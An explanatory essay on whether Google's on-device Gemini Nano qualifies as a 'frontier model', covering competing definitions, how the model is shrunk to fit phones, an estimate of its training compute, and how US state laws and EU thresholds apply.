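# Is Gemini Nano a Frontier Model? On-Device Language Models and the Meaning of "Frontier"

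## What does "frontier model" usually mean?

In ordinary use, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The phrase spread in 2023, when researchers, companies and governments wanted a name for the systems they thought most needed oversight. Lawmakers have since written rules based on the idea, but the rules differ in which models they cover.

Google's Gemini family includes both very large models that run in the company's data centres and Gemini Nano, a language model small enough to run on a phone or in the Chrome browser. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the US think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) counted seven frontier models in May 2026, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone who reads that list and then finds "Gemini" in a phone's settings could reasonably wonder whether the phone contains a frontier model too. The brand name doesn't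 settle the question, because the answer depends on what "frontier" means, and people have used the word to mean rather different things.

### The basic terms

Most definitions start from the *foundation model*, an AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. OpenAI's GPT-3 is a standard example, since it can answer questions, translate and summarise. Most people would exclude a system that can only write music.

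A model's *parameters*, or weights, are the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does with an input. A straight line fitted to points on a graph has two, its slope and its height. A language model for a phone has up to a few billion. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size.

Language models process and produce text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a model may split "unlikely" into "un" and "likely". In the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to improve the predictions.

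*Training compute* is the total arithmetic used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps such as an addition or a multiplication. The figure 10^26 FLOP comes up often in debates about frontier models. A chip doing a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to perform that many, so developers run many chips at once. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips running for weeks or months. Compute grows with both the number of parameters and the number of tokens the model reads, so a small model trained on a great deal of text can use more compute than its size suggests.

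### How the term took hold in 2023

People used the word "frontier" to describe technology long before they applied it to chatbots. The blog Making Science Public (2023) quotes dictionary examples of "frontier technology" from 1955, about guided missiles, and from 2018, about a group of technologies that included AI. *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Sanders and Schneier, 2024) dates the term "frontier AI" to 2018 or earlier. Four definitions of the term appeared within about six months in 2023.

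*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., May 2023), a paper about testing models for dangerous abilities, gives what it calls a loose definition. A frontier model is close to, or above, the average ability of the most capable existing models, and also differs from other models in scale, design or its resulting mix of abilities. The paper includes the second condition because researchers understand novel models less well. It also acknowledges that any "average" depends on judgement about which tests to include and how to weight them.

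Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) added potential danger to the definition. It defines a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Its examples of these capabilities include enabling a non-expert to design and make a biological or chemical weapon, and evading human control through deception.

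The word "could" matters because Anderljung and colleagues saw no sign that any model then in use had such capabilities, though they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might. On a strict reading, their definition mostly covered models that did not exist yet. It also left out narrow systems, even dangerous ones, because more targeted laws would suit those better. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that the definition was not precise enough for regulation.

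In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up an industry body for frontier models, which they defined only by ability. Their joint announcement, published on Google's blog as *Frontier Model Forum*, describes them as large-scale models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this definition is strange, because a model stops meeting it on the day of its release, when it becomes one of the existing models.

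The UK government's wording avoids the difficulty. In November 2023 it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), describes frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. That description doesn't mention danger, although officials chose the topic because of the risks and kept room on the agenda for narrow systems that might also be dangerous. The government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* gave as examples the language models underlying ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, the Google chatbot later renamed Gemini.

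Current usage mostly follows the British wording. Bengio and colleagues note that "frontier AI" is "sometimes used" for AI that matches or exceeds today's most advanced, and they use it to mean particularly capable general-purpose AI. The Frontier Model Forum has also moved toward the British wording. Its *Our mission* uses "frontier AI" broadly for state-of-the-art general-purpose models, a group the Forum expects to change as the field progresses.

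The Frontier Model Forum uses a more precise definition to decide which companies may join. A frontier model must outperform all other models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months, either on ordinary benchmarks or on assessments of high-risk capabilities. The rule is deliberately generous, since a model can trail the newest ones and still qualify. It is also one of the few definitions that an outsider could apply using dates and test scores. A model released in December 2026, for example, would have to outperform every model that was already in wide use in December 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5.

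A broader definition comes from the World Internet Conference's November 2026 report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, whose contributors came from Chinese companies and universities and from several other countries. The definition covers models at the frontier of capability in general-purpose *or* specialised domains, and the agents and robots that developers build on them. A system that leads in a single field would therefore count, which Anderljung and colleagues had ruled out. The report expressly sets no parameter or compute threshold, and treats the boundary as moving with technical progress and with the tools and permissions people give a model.

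Most of these bodies care about frontier models because of severe risk, but few definitions other than the one in *Frontier AI Regulation* include that risk as a criterion.

### Five things a definition can measure

Defining a frontier model as "among the most capable" is good enough for conversation, but a legal definition must let a company find out whether the law applies to it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, distinguishes five elements that a definition can use, alone or in combination.

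Technical inputs are the easiest to work with. They include training compute, the number of parameters, and the size and type of the training data. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, so everyone can know in advance whether a rule will cover a planned model, and others can verify the figure. Of the three inputs, compute tracks performance most closely, and it is hard to manipulate. But algorithms improve, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year, and a threshold that covered every important model when legislators wrote it will start to miss some. Anderljung and colleagues also noted that someone could download a model below the threshold and train it further until its total compute exceeds the threshold.

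A definition can instead use capability, meaning what the model can do. Developers and regulators usually judge this from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A capability test does not become outdated when algorithms improve, but it can't be run until the model exists, which is too late to govern training but not release. Benchmarks also measure capability poorly. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which test results before release often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. A single score also hides uneven performance, since leading systems, as they note, pass difficult tests while failing at some simple things.

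"Frontier model" could also be defined directly by risk, which is what governments care about. Such a definition could exclude a model that is very capable but demonstrably harmless. But nobody measures risk well. Evaluators need a trained model to test, as they do for capability, and then they have to judge what people might do with it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes the science of rigorous safety evaluation as still in its infancy.

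A model can also count as frontier because little is known about it. The institute calls this an epistemic element, and of the five it is perhaps the closest to what the word "frontier" suggests. US chemicals law uses a similar criterion. The Environmental Protection Agency lists the substances that companies make or have made in the country, and any substance not on the list is legally "new" and faces extra requirements. By analogy, a model would be frontier until regulators understood it. Officials could in principle apply this criterion at any stage, before training or long after release, but they would need either a procedure for sorting models into known and unknown or a proxy. Compute has served as the proxy. When the US government and California's legislature took up the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, in 2023 and 2024, the most capable models had used about half of that or less, so nobody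 had experience with models above it.

Finally, deployment context covers who uses a model and how many users it has. The reasoning is that some harms grow with the number of users, and that a model only for the military raises different concerns from one sold to the public. The EU's AI Act lists the number of business users and end users among the factors that officials may weigh. Developers can forecast these figures but can only count them after release. Deployment context is inadequate as the only test, because the number of users is weak evidence of what the model can do to any of them. However, a small model in very wide use stands out more on this criterion than on any other.

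Three of these elements, risk, capability and compute, are linked. Governments want to prevent harm, but harm is hard to measure in advance, so they use capability as a proxy for risk. Capability is hard to measure before training, so they use compute as a proxy for capability.

There is decent evidence for both links. Research on scaling, summarized by Anderljung and colleagues, shows that more training compute has reliably improved performance on the tasks developers train for and on many related ones. Shevlane and colleagues observed that a more capable model also has more ways to cause harm, because it can do well at a wider range of tasks.

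Either link can fail, however. A developer with better data or a better algorithm can get high capability from modest compute. A model with little general ability can also be dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers had a narrow drug-discovery system search for the most toxic molecules it could find. It returned over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. A compute threshold for general-purpose models would not have caught that system. Once a threshold carries legal duties, developers also have a reason to stay just under it, which makes it a worse guide to capability and risk.

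A compute threshold is still useful for exempting small developers, though it is much worse at identifying every dangerous model. Anderljung and colleagues considered a threshold of 10^26 FLOP partly to assure small companies and academics that the rules would not apply to them. Training at that scale cost close to $100 million or more at the time, so any developer that crossed the threshold could presumably afford to comply.

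### Moving lines and fixed lines

Definitions of "frontier" also differ in whether the standard changes over time. Some compare a model with the best current models, while others use a fixed threshold, such as an amount of compute.

On a comparative definition, a model can lose frontier status without getting worse, as GPT-4 did when other models overtook it. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs summaries 1 November* (2023) identifies the latest frontier systems as "GPT4 and equivalents" in its summary of a session on misuse, which the Canadian minister François-Philippe Champagne chaired at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Sexton's list of May 2026 has GPT-5.5 as OpenAI's entry and does not include GPT-4. A new model with exactly GPT-4's abilities would also fall short today, though it would have been at the frontier in 2023.

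Whether the moving line is a fault depends on the category's purpose. It suits watching for new abilities, because what GPT-4 can do is now familiar, but it is less clearly right for preventing harm. Participants in the same session concluded that GPT-4 and its equivalents made it slightly easier for unskilled people to carry out attacks, and those models still give that help after a better one arrives. Better defence might reduce the danger. Anderljung and colleagues allowed for this when they described frontier AI as a "dynamic category", which a model could leave because society had learned to protect itself.

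A model that passes a fixed compute threshold stays above it, so the number of models above the threshold grows over time. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and California's and New York's are 10^26. Sexton, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, reports that at least 30 models had passed the European threshold by June 2025, but only a handful had passed the American one. The projections for 2030 are 357 and 239 models, respectively. A category with hundreds of members is hardly a frontier in the everyday sense, though it may still be a useful list of models to regulate.

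A numerical threshold like this can become outdated if it isn't maintained, as happened with US export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s. Officials defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform each second. Commercial machines soon reached the limit, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly to avoid harming the American computer industry, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. Eventually the unit of measurement became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

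The two designs can be combined. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a compute threshold that falls by formula as algorithms become more efficient, much as some dollar amounts in US law rise with inflation. Legislators can also set a performance threshold instead of a compute threshold. An early draft of a 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed in a later form, would have covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024. That draft would have applied to a small, efficient model once it reached that level of performance, however little compute its training used.

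### The objection to the word itself

Some critics would rather drop the term. Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology* (*AI and Ethics*), treats the label as a source of harm and calls on readers to reject "so-called 'frontier AI'". Sanders and Schneier object to the metaphor because of its history. They write that the idea of a frontier with land up for grabs gave people permission for imperialism and exploitation throughout American history, and they think it could easily do the same with AI.

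A milder complaint is that the word is flattering. Making Science Public finds the dictionary sense of "frontier" as an adjective quite positive, because even the 1955 sentence about guided missiles stressed innovation. A company that calls its own product a frontier model is praising it and also placing it in a category that some governments regulate. Readers can easily notice the praise and miss the regulatory meaning.

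Defenders of the term usually reply with practical reasons. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends "frontier AI" for discussing the most advanced models at a given moment, but cautions that governance should extend beyond those models. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) notes Helfrich's criticism but keeps the term. It also distinguishes "general-purpose AI", which emphasises breadth, from "frontier AI", which is relative to what existing models can do. Replacing "frontier" with "general-purpose" would therefore lose the comparison with the state of the art, which is the main reason to use the term.

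That reply shows that the category needs a name, but not that the name has to be "frontier model". The EU's legislators used "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and the US executive order of October 2023 used "dual-use foundation models", for roughly the same class of systems. The literature review *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* argues that the choice of terms can affect policy agendas and how well laws work, so the dispute is more than pedantry. But I don't expect the metaphor to matter much when deciding whether a model on a phone is a frontier model, because a threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers the same models whatever legislators call them.

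## What is Gemini Nano, and how is it made to fit on a phone?

Gemini Nano is the smallest member of Google's Gemini family. It is an on-device model, which means it runs on the user's own phone or computer rather than on Google's servers. On Android phones, a system service called AICore keeps one copy of the model for all apps to share. When an app sends AICore a request, such as a message to proofread, the phone's own chips produce the answer. Features built this way therefore work without an internet connection, and developers don't pay for server time.

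Most of Nano's tasks are small. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*, a guide for app developers, lists summarising articles and chats, correcting grammar, rewriting short messages in another tone, and describing images. Developers can also write their own prompts, or have Nano call an app's tools over several steps. Android Authority's *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* (2026) describes Rambler, a voice-typing feature on the newest Pixel phones that types a tidied version of what the user says when they stumble, repeat a phrase or change their mind.

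The Gemini assistant is a separate product from Gemini Nano, and Nano may have no part in the assistant's answers on a phone. In a talk written up as AI Engineer's *Gemini Nano on Android* (2026), someone asked Google's Florina Muntenescu whether an assistant on their phone worked out the outside temperature locally, and she said she expected the answer came from a server.

### Four generations

Google introduced Nano alongside the larger Pro and Ultra in *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models. Nano came in two sizes, with 1.8 billion parameters for phones with little memory and 3.25 billion for phones with more. *Gemini* describes Ultra as advancing the state of the art and Nano as advancing "the frontier of efficiency".

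Google calls the next two versions nano-v2 and nano-v3. Phones with nano-v2 include Samsung's Galaxy Z Fold7 and the Xiaomi 15. Nano-v3 arrived with the Pixel 10 in August 2025, according to *The latest Gemini Nano with on-device ML Kit GenAI APIs* (Chang, Huang and Yan, 2025). Samsung's Galaxy S26 also has it. A phone's version can change after its release. Google used to list the Pixel 9 under nano-v2 and now lists it under nano-v3.

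Google's device list doesn't include a parameter count for either version, but the Android Developers Blog (2025) says nano-v3 has the same architecture as Gemma 3n, one of Google's open models, which anyone can download. Gemma 3n has 5 or 8 billion parameters depending on the version, according to Campus Technology's *Google Launches Lightweight Gemma 3n, Expanding Edge AI Efforts* (2025). Those numbers are only a guide to nano-v3's size, because two models can share an architecture and still differ in size.

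The current generation is Gemini Nano 4. *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2026) previewed it on 2 April 2026 and described the new Gemma 4 models as its foundation. Of its two versions, Nano 4 Fast uses the Gemma 4 model E2B, and Nano 4 Full uses the larger E4B (9to5Google, *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year*, 2026).

Nano 4 has since shipped on Samsung's new foldable phones, according to *Optimize your apps for the next generation of Samsung Galaxy devices* (Imtiaz and Montemayor, 22 July 2026). *Gemini Nano 4 is finally here with Samsung's latest foldables* (Gangwar, 2026) identifies them as the first devices to have it. Google now lists seven Nano 4 phones: the Galaxy Z Flip8, Z Fold8 and Z Fold8 Ultra, and the four models of the Pixel 11.

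The most detailed public figures for this generation are for Gemma 4. The Nano 4 that runs on phones may differ slightly, because Google optimised it further for Android hardware.

### What a phone allows

Memory is the tightest limit. Developers usually train and release models with 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, so a model with 4 billion parameters takes 8 GB. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the same model takes 2 GB.

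Google's most advanced phone features, which it sells as Gemini Intelligence, require at least 12 GB of memory, according to Android Authority. The operating system and open apps need much of that, so a 2 GB model fits but an 8 GB one barely would. Some of the largest open models have a trillion parameters, which take up 500 GB even at 4 bits each. At one bit each they would still take up 125 GB, about ten times the memory of a 12 GB phone. Compression alone can't make a model that large fit, so a phone needs one with far fewer parameters.

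Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read from memory, limits how fast a phone can generate text. A language model produces one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read nearly all the weights it is using. If those weights take up 2.3 GB, producing 20 tokens a second requires reading 46 GB a second. At 16 bits per weight, the same model would need about 180 GB a second, which is more than phone memory can deliver.

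AI Engineer's *Tiny LLMs and on-device agents with LiteRT-LM* (2026), based on a talk by Google's Cormac Brick, gives figures that show the effect for Gemma 4 E2B on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap hobbyist computer. It processes 133 prompt tokens per second but generates only 8 answer tokens per second. The computer can process many prompt tokens in one pass through the weights because the whole prompt is available from the start, but each answer token depends on the one before it and needs its own pass.

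All this reading and arithmetic drains the battery. Oli Gaymond, who spoke alongside Muntenescu in AI Engineer's account, said that running Nano nonstop would empty a phone fairly quickly, but that 10 or 20 uses a day were no concern. AICore limits use by giving each app a quota and refusing requests from apps in the background. The energy also turns into heat. A phone has no fan, so it has to slow its chips down when it gets too hot, and a model may not run as well after ten minutes of use as it did in the first ten seconds.

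### Distillation

A model with few parameters fits on a phone, but it is normally worse than a large one trained on the same text. Developers can narrow the gap through distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher".

In ordinary training, the text supplies one correct answer at each position. If the text contains "The cat sat on the mat", training at the last word raises the probability that the model gives to "mat" and lowers the probability of every other word. It lowers "sofa" as well as "seventeen", even though "sofa" would also have been a good ending.

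A teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token. It might give 50% to "mat", 30% to "sofa" and 20% to "floor", with almost nothing for "seventeen". The student then trains to match those probabilities. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on an earlier generation of its open models, gives the quantity to minimise:

−Σ P_T(x | c) · log P_S(x | c)

Here c is the text so far, x runs over the possible next tokens, P_T is the teacher's probability for a token and P_S is the student's. The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Ordinary training uses the same formula, with P_T set to 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all others.

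The difference matters even when the student already ranks the right word first. If the student gives "mat" a probability of 80%, ordinary training on this sentence would push it toward 100%, while distillation would lower it toward 50% and raise "sofa" and "floor". Learning the same thing from raw text would take many sentences that begin alike and end differently. The teacher's probabilities in effect summarize those sentences, so the student gets more information from each position in the text.

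Doing this in full would take a lot of computation, since Google's recent models have a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens and train on trillions of tokens. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a shortcut. At each position, Google samples 256 tokens, favouring those to which the teacher assigns higher probabilities, sets the teacher's probabilities for the rest to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Google trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on 4 trillion tokens. It then used distillation again, with a large teacher already tuned to follow instructions, before a final round of reinforcement learning.

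Distillation doesn't transfer everything the teacher knows. *Distillation of Large Language Models via Concrete Score Matching* (2025) points out that much of the teacher's knowledge is lost when its raw scores become probabilities, because most of the unlikely tokens end up with probabilities so close to zero that the student gets nearly the same signal about all of them. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* describes a common finding that small models learn more from smaller teachers, though Google's researchers suspect that this comes from the settings typically used in such studies.

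Google has disclosed very little about which large model taught each version of Nano. *Gemini* describes the first Nano's teachers only as "larger Gemini models". Google's developer guide, which covers all three later versions, doesn't name a teacher for any of them.

It is unclear whether Nano 4 had a teacher at all. Android Authority (2026) wrote that Google had "distilled" E2B and E4B down to their size, but people also use that word loosely to mean "shrunk". *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google's own account of these models, never mentions distillation. It does describe the first and later stages of training as similar to Gemma 3's, except that the later stage adds a mode in which the model reasons before it answers. All the Gemma 3 models learned by distillation, and Google is unlikely to have called the recipe similar if it had dropped such a central part. Nano 4's base therefore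 very probably had a teacher, but this is an inference from two reports, and it doesn't identify the teacher. The uncertainty has some practical importance because some rules treat a distilled model differently from one trained on text alone.

### Quantization

Quantization means storing each parameter with fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, a 4-bit number 16, and a 2-bit number four.

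Suppose the weights in one part of a model lie between −0.8 and 0.7. The developer can store one scale of 0.1 for the whole group and each weight as a whole number from −8 to 7, which fits in 4 bits. A weight of 0.237 is stored as 2, which the phone multiplies by the scale to get 0.2. An error of that size in one weight hardly matters, and many of the errors across billions of weights cancel out, but the model loses more accuracy as the number of bits falls.

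Developers can repair some of the damage by training the model with the rounding already in place. For Gemma 3, Google typically did this for about 5,000 extra steps, training the rounded model to match the probabilities produced by the unrounded one.

The first Nano used 4 bits per parameter, which works out at about 0.9 GB for the smaller version and 1.6 GB for the larger. Gemma 4's format for phones goes further and mixes 4-bit and 2-bit weights. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives these sizes for the weights that handle text:

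| Gemma 4 model | At 16 bits | Quantized |
|---|---|---|
| E2B (base of Nano 4 Fast) | 4.6 GB | 0.8 GB |
| E4B (base of Nano 4 Full) | 9.0 GB | 2.3 GB |
| 12B | 24.0 GB | 7.65 GB |
| 31B | 64.0 GB | 19.2 GB |

E2B uses a little under 3 bits of memory per parameter, and E4B uses about 4. The 12-billion-parameter model would take up most of the memory on a 12 GB phone, which helps explain why Google based Nano 4 on the two smallest models.

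Google says quantization has a minimal effect on quality. That may well be right, but the report has no separate text scores for the quantized versions. The published test results for E2B and E4B could therefore overstate how well the model performs on a phone, though probably only slightly.

### Effective parameters

The "E" in E2B and E4B stands for "effective". Effective parameters are the ones that must stay in working memory while the model runs. Google DeepMind lists E2B as having 2.3 billion effective parameters out of 5.1 billion in total, and E4B as having 4.5 billion out of 8 billion.

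The rest can stay out of memory because of how the model uses them. A language model first looks up each token in a table, which has one row per token, to get a list of numbers called an embedding. The token then passes through a series of layers, each of which does a large calculation. Most models have one embedding table at the start. Gemma 3n and the small Gemma 4 models also have a table for every layer, which Google calls per-layer embeddings.

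In E2B, which has 35 layers, these extra tables hold 2.34 billion parameters. But the model only looks things up in them, and it needs just one row from each table per token, or roughly 9,000 numbers in total. The main calculation, by contrast, uses all of its weights for every token.

The phone can therefore leave the tables in storage, which has much more space than memory. Brick explained in AI Engineer's write-up that the software fetches only the rows required, hundreds or thousands of bytes per token. The operating system can clear old rows from memory when memory runs short.

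The published counts for E2B are consistent with this. The main calculation uses 1.87 billion parameters and the ordinary embedding table has 0.4 billion, which together make up the 2.3 billion "effective" parameters. The extra tables add 2.34 billion, and the components that process images and sound add about 0.46 billion, for a full total of just over 5 billion.

This method saves memory, but the user still has to download and store the whole model. Android Authority gives sizes of 4.2 GB and 5.9 GB for the two preview models, and Gaymond put the models Google was shipping at roughly 3 to 4 GB in total. Their size is the main reason to keep one shared copy per phone, since few people would accept such a large download for every app.

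The effective count is the right one for judging whether the model fits in memory. Totals are better for measuring how much Nano has grown, because Google's figures for the first generation were ordinary totals. The larger version has grown from 3.25 billion parameters to 8 billion in total. Comparing the original 3.25 billion with the newer effective count of 4.5 billion understates that growth.

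A running model needs memory for its weights and for a cache of intermediate results from the text so far, which it would otherwise have to recalculate for every new token. The cache grows with the length of the text. In Google's test of a 2-billion-parameter model on 32,000 tokens, the cache added 60% to memory use when every layer covered the whole text, but less than 15% when some layers covered only the latest 1,024 tokens, with very little loss of accuracy. Gemma 4 also lets some layers share a cache, and its E4B model needs only 0.14 GB of cache for 32,000 tokens.

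### Multi-token prediction

A model that fits in memory can still be slow if the phone has to read all the model's weights again for every token. The usual remedy is speculative decoding. A small, fast model called a drafter proposes the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass. The phone keeps the tokens that match what the main model would have produced and discards everything from the first mismatch onward.

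*Accelerating Gemini Nano models on Pixel with frozen Multi-Token Prediction* (Cohen and Ramanovich, June 2026) describes an improved drafter for nano-v3. Google's engineers froze the finished model's weights, attached a small component to its last layers and trained only that component. An ordinary drafter uses only the text, but this one also uses the main model's internal results and cache, so its predictions are more accurate.

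On Pixel 9 phones, the new drafter made text generation at least 50% faster than separate drafters of similar size did, depending on the task, and it saved up to 130 MB of memory. The speedup over plain token-by-token generation should be larger. In features such as notification summaries, the drafter correctly predicts nearly two additional tokens per pass, so the phone generates almost three tokens each time it reads the weights.

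The drafter makes nano-v3 faster but no more capable. The main model still checks every token, and Cohen and Ramanovich stress that the output is bit-for-bit identical to what it would have been without the drafter. Google has built similar drafters into Gemma 4 from the start. Chou and Chang put Nano 4 at up to four times the speed of earlier versions, with up to 60% less battery use. Nano 4 is a new model, so its abilities changed as well as its speed.

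### Comparable models

Other companies' on-device models are similar in size. Brick describes the models that come with a phone's operating system as typically having 2 to 5 billion parameters. The on-device model that Apple described in 2025 had about 3 billion, stored at 2 bits each, or roughly 0.75 GB in total. Microsoft's Phi Silica, announced in 2024 for Windows laptops with AI chips, had 3.3 billion. A laptop has more memory than a phone, but it also has to leave most of it to other programs.

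## Do the laws on frontier AI reach a model of this size?

No American law with a compute threshold covers a model as small as Gemini Nano, nor would the main bill before Congress. European law probably covers it, but only as an ordinary general-purpose model, not as one with systemic risk. Most of these rules depend on training compute. Google doesn't publish that figure for Nano, so it has to be estimated.

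### An estimate of Nano's training compute

Engineers usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. A language model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process a token, and calculating how to adjust each parameter takes about four more operations. Training a model with 4 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

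Google's model card for Gemma 3n, *gemma-3n-E4B-it*, lists about 11 trillion training tokens and an effective size of 4 billion parameters. According to the Android Developers Blog, nano-v3, a version of Gemini Nano, has the same architecture. If it also has the same effective size and was trained on the same number of tokens, its training took about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

The effective parameter count is the right one to use here because the lookup tables it excludes need almost no arithmetic. Using all 8 billion stored parameters would only double the estimate, to 5.3 × 10^23.

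The pre-training section of *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives no token count for the models on which Nano 4 is based. If Google again used 11 trillion tokens, training E4B would have taken about 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP and E2B about 1.5 × 10^23. Google may well have used more. Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models in 2025, which would bring E4B to 9.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

The main legal thresholds are 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. This table compares them with the Gemma 3n estimate:

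| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it applies | Threshold ÷ estimate | Tokens a 4-billion-parameter model would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU: indicates a general-purpose model | 0.4 | 4.2 trillion |
| 10^25 | EU: presumption of systemic risk | 38 | 420 trillion |
| 10^26 | California, New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act bill | 380 | 4,200 trillion |

The estimate leaves out training after the first stage, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and any extra training Google did to turn a Gemma model into Nano. That work would have to use hundreds of times as much compute as the first stage for Nano to reach the American threshold.

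The hardware offers a rough check. Google trained E4B on 6,144 of its TPU v6e chips, each of which can do up to about 918 trillion operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a typical average, training would take a day and a half to reach 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP, 51 days to reach 10^25 and almost 17 months to reach 10^26. Google hasn't published how long the training took, so the number of chips alone can't rule out 10^25. But to reach that level, Google would have had to train E4B on about 370 trillion tokens, ten times as many as were used for Qwen3.

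The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three. That wouldn't affect the result under any American law, but it could matter at the EU's lowest threshold.

### The first American definitions

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* quotes the two definitions of a "dual-use foundation model" in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. Under the main definition, a model had to contain "at least tens of billions of parameters" and be applicable in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

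Nano would have fallen below the minimum number of parameters. Nano 4 Full's base has about 8 billion, even with its lookup tables included. Better abilities would not have changed this, because the minimum concerned only size.

The second definition set which models companies had to report until the Department of Commerce wrote its own technical conditions. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23. Nano's estimated compute is above the lower threshold, but that threshold would not apply because Nano learned mostly from ordinary text, code, images and sound. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

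California's SB 1047 came next. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with that many operations in 2024. Of all the American definitions, this second test was the most likely to eventually cover a phone model.

It would have been awkward to apply, because no such model existed in 2024. The first to pass 10^26 was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Grok 3 can stand in for the missing 2024 model. It scored 79.9% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, without using its reasoning mode. E4B scores 69.4% and E2B 60.0%, both with reasoning turned on, so Nano 4 would probably have fallen short. Gemma 4's 31-billion-parameter model, which scores 85.2%,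 might have met the standard.

Companies and other critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and legislators dropped the performance test. The final text covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

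The May version would have come to cover efficient models as algorithms improved. Under the final version, cheaper computing would have exempted some models, since a developer might one day train one with more than 10^26 operations for less than $100 million.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. One of his reasons was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a law with the same compute threshold and no performance test.

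### The three state laws

That law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has been in force since January 2026. According to the definitions reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, a foundation model is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

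Nano meets all three conditions for a foundation model, so only the compute figure excludes it.

The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". This rule prevents a company from splitting one large training effort into several smaller runs. It could also affect a small model that the developer made by cutting down a large one and training it further.

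Google appears not to have made Nano 4's base that way. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), filed under EU rules, states that Gemma 4 "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". Nano 4 is an adapted version of Gemma 4, so its total should include the compute for its Gemma base, as the estimate above does. According to the filing, Gemini 3 models generated some of the training data, but whether a larger model's compute should count in such cases is a separate question.

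SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is also limited to frontier models. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. If Nano somehow gave the same help, the harm could be just as serious, but the risk would not meet the law's definition.

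New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the state's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, according to Gluck (2026) in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. She had already agreed changes with the legislature. New York governors can negotiate such changes before signing a bill, and the legislature then passes them separately, according to KPMG. Hochul signed the law making these changes on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

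Amendments to New York's RAISE Act narrowed the definition. Maldonado reports that the act originally had a similar compute threshold, a minimum compute cost of $100 million and a provision covering distilled models. The amendments removed the last two and adopted California's wording. The original version therefore came closer than California's law to covering small models made from large ones.

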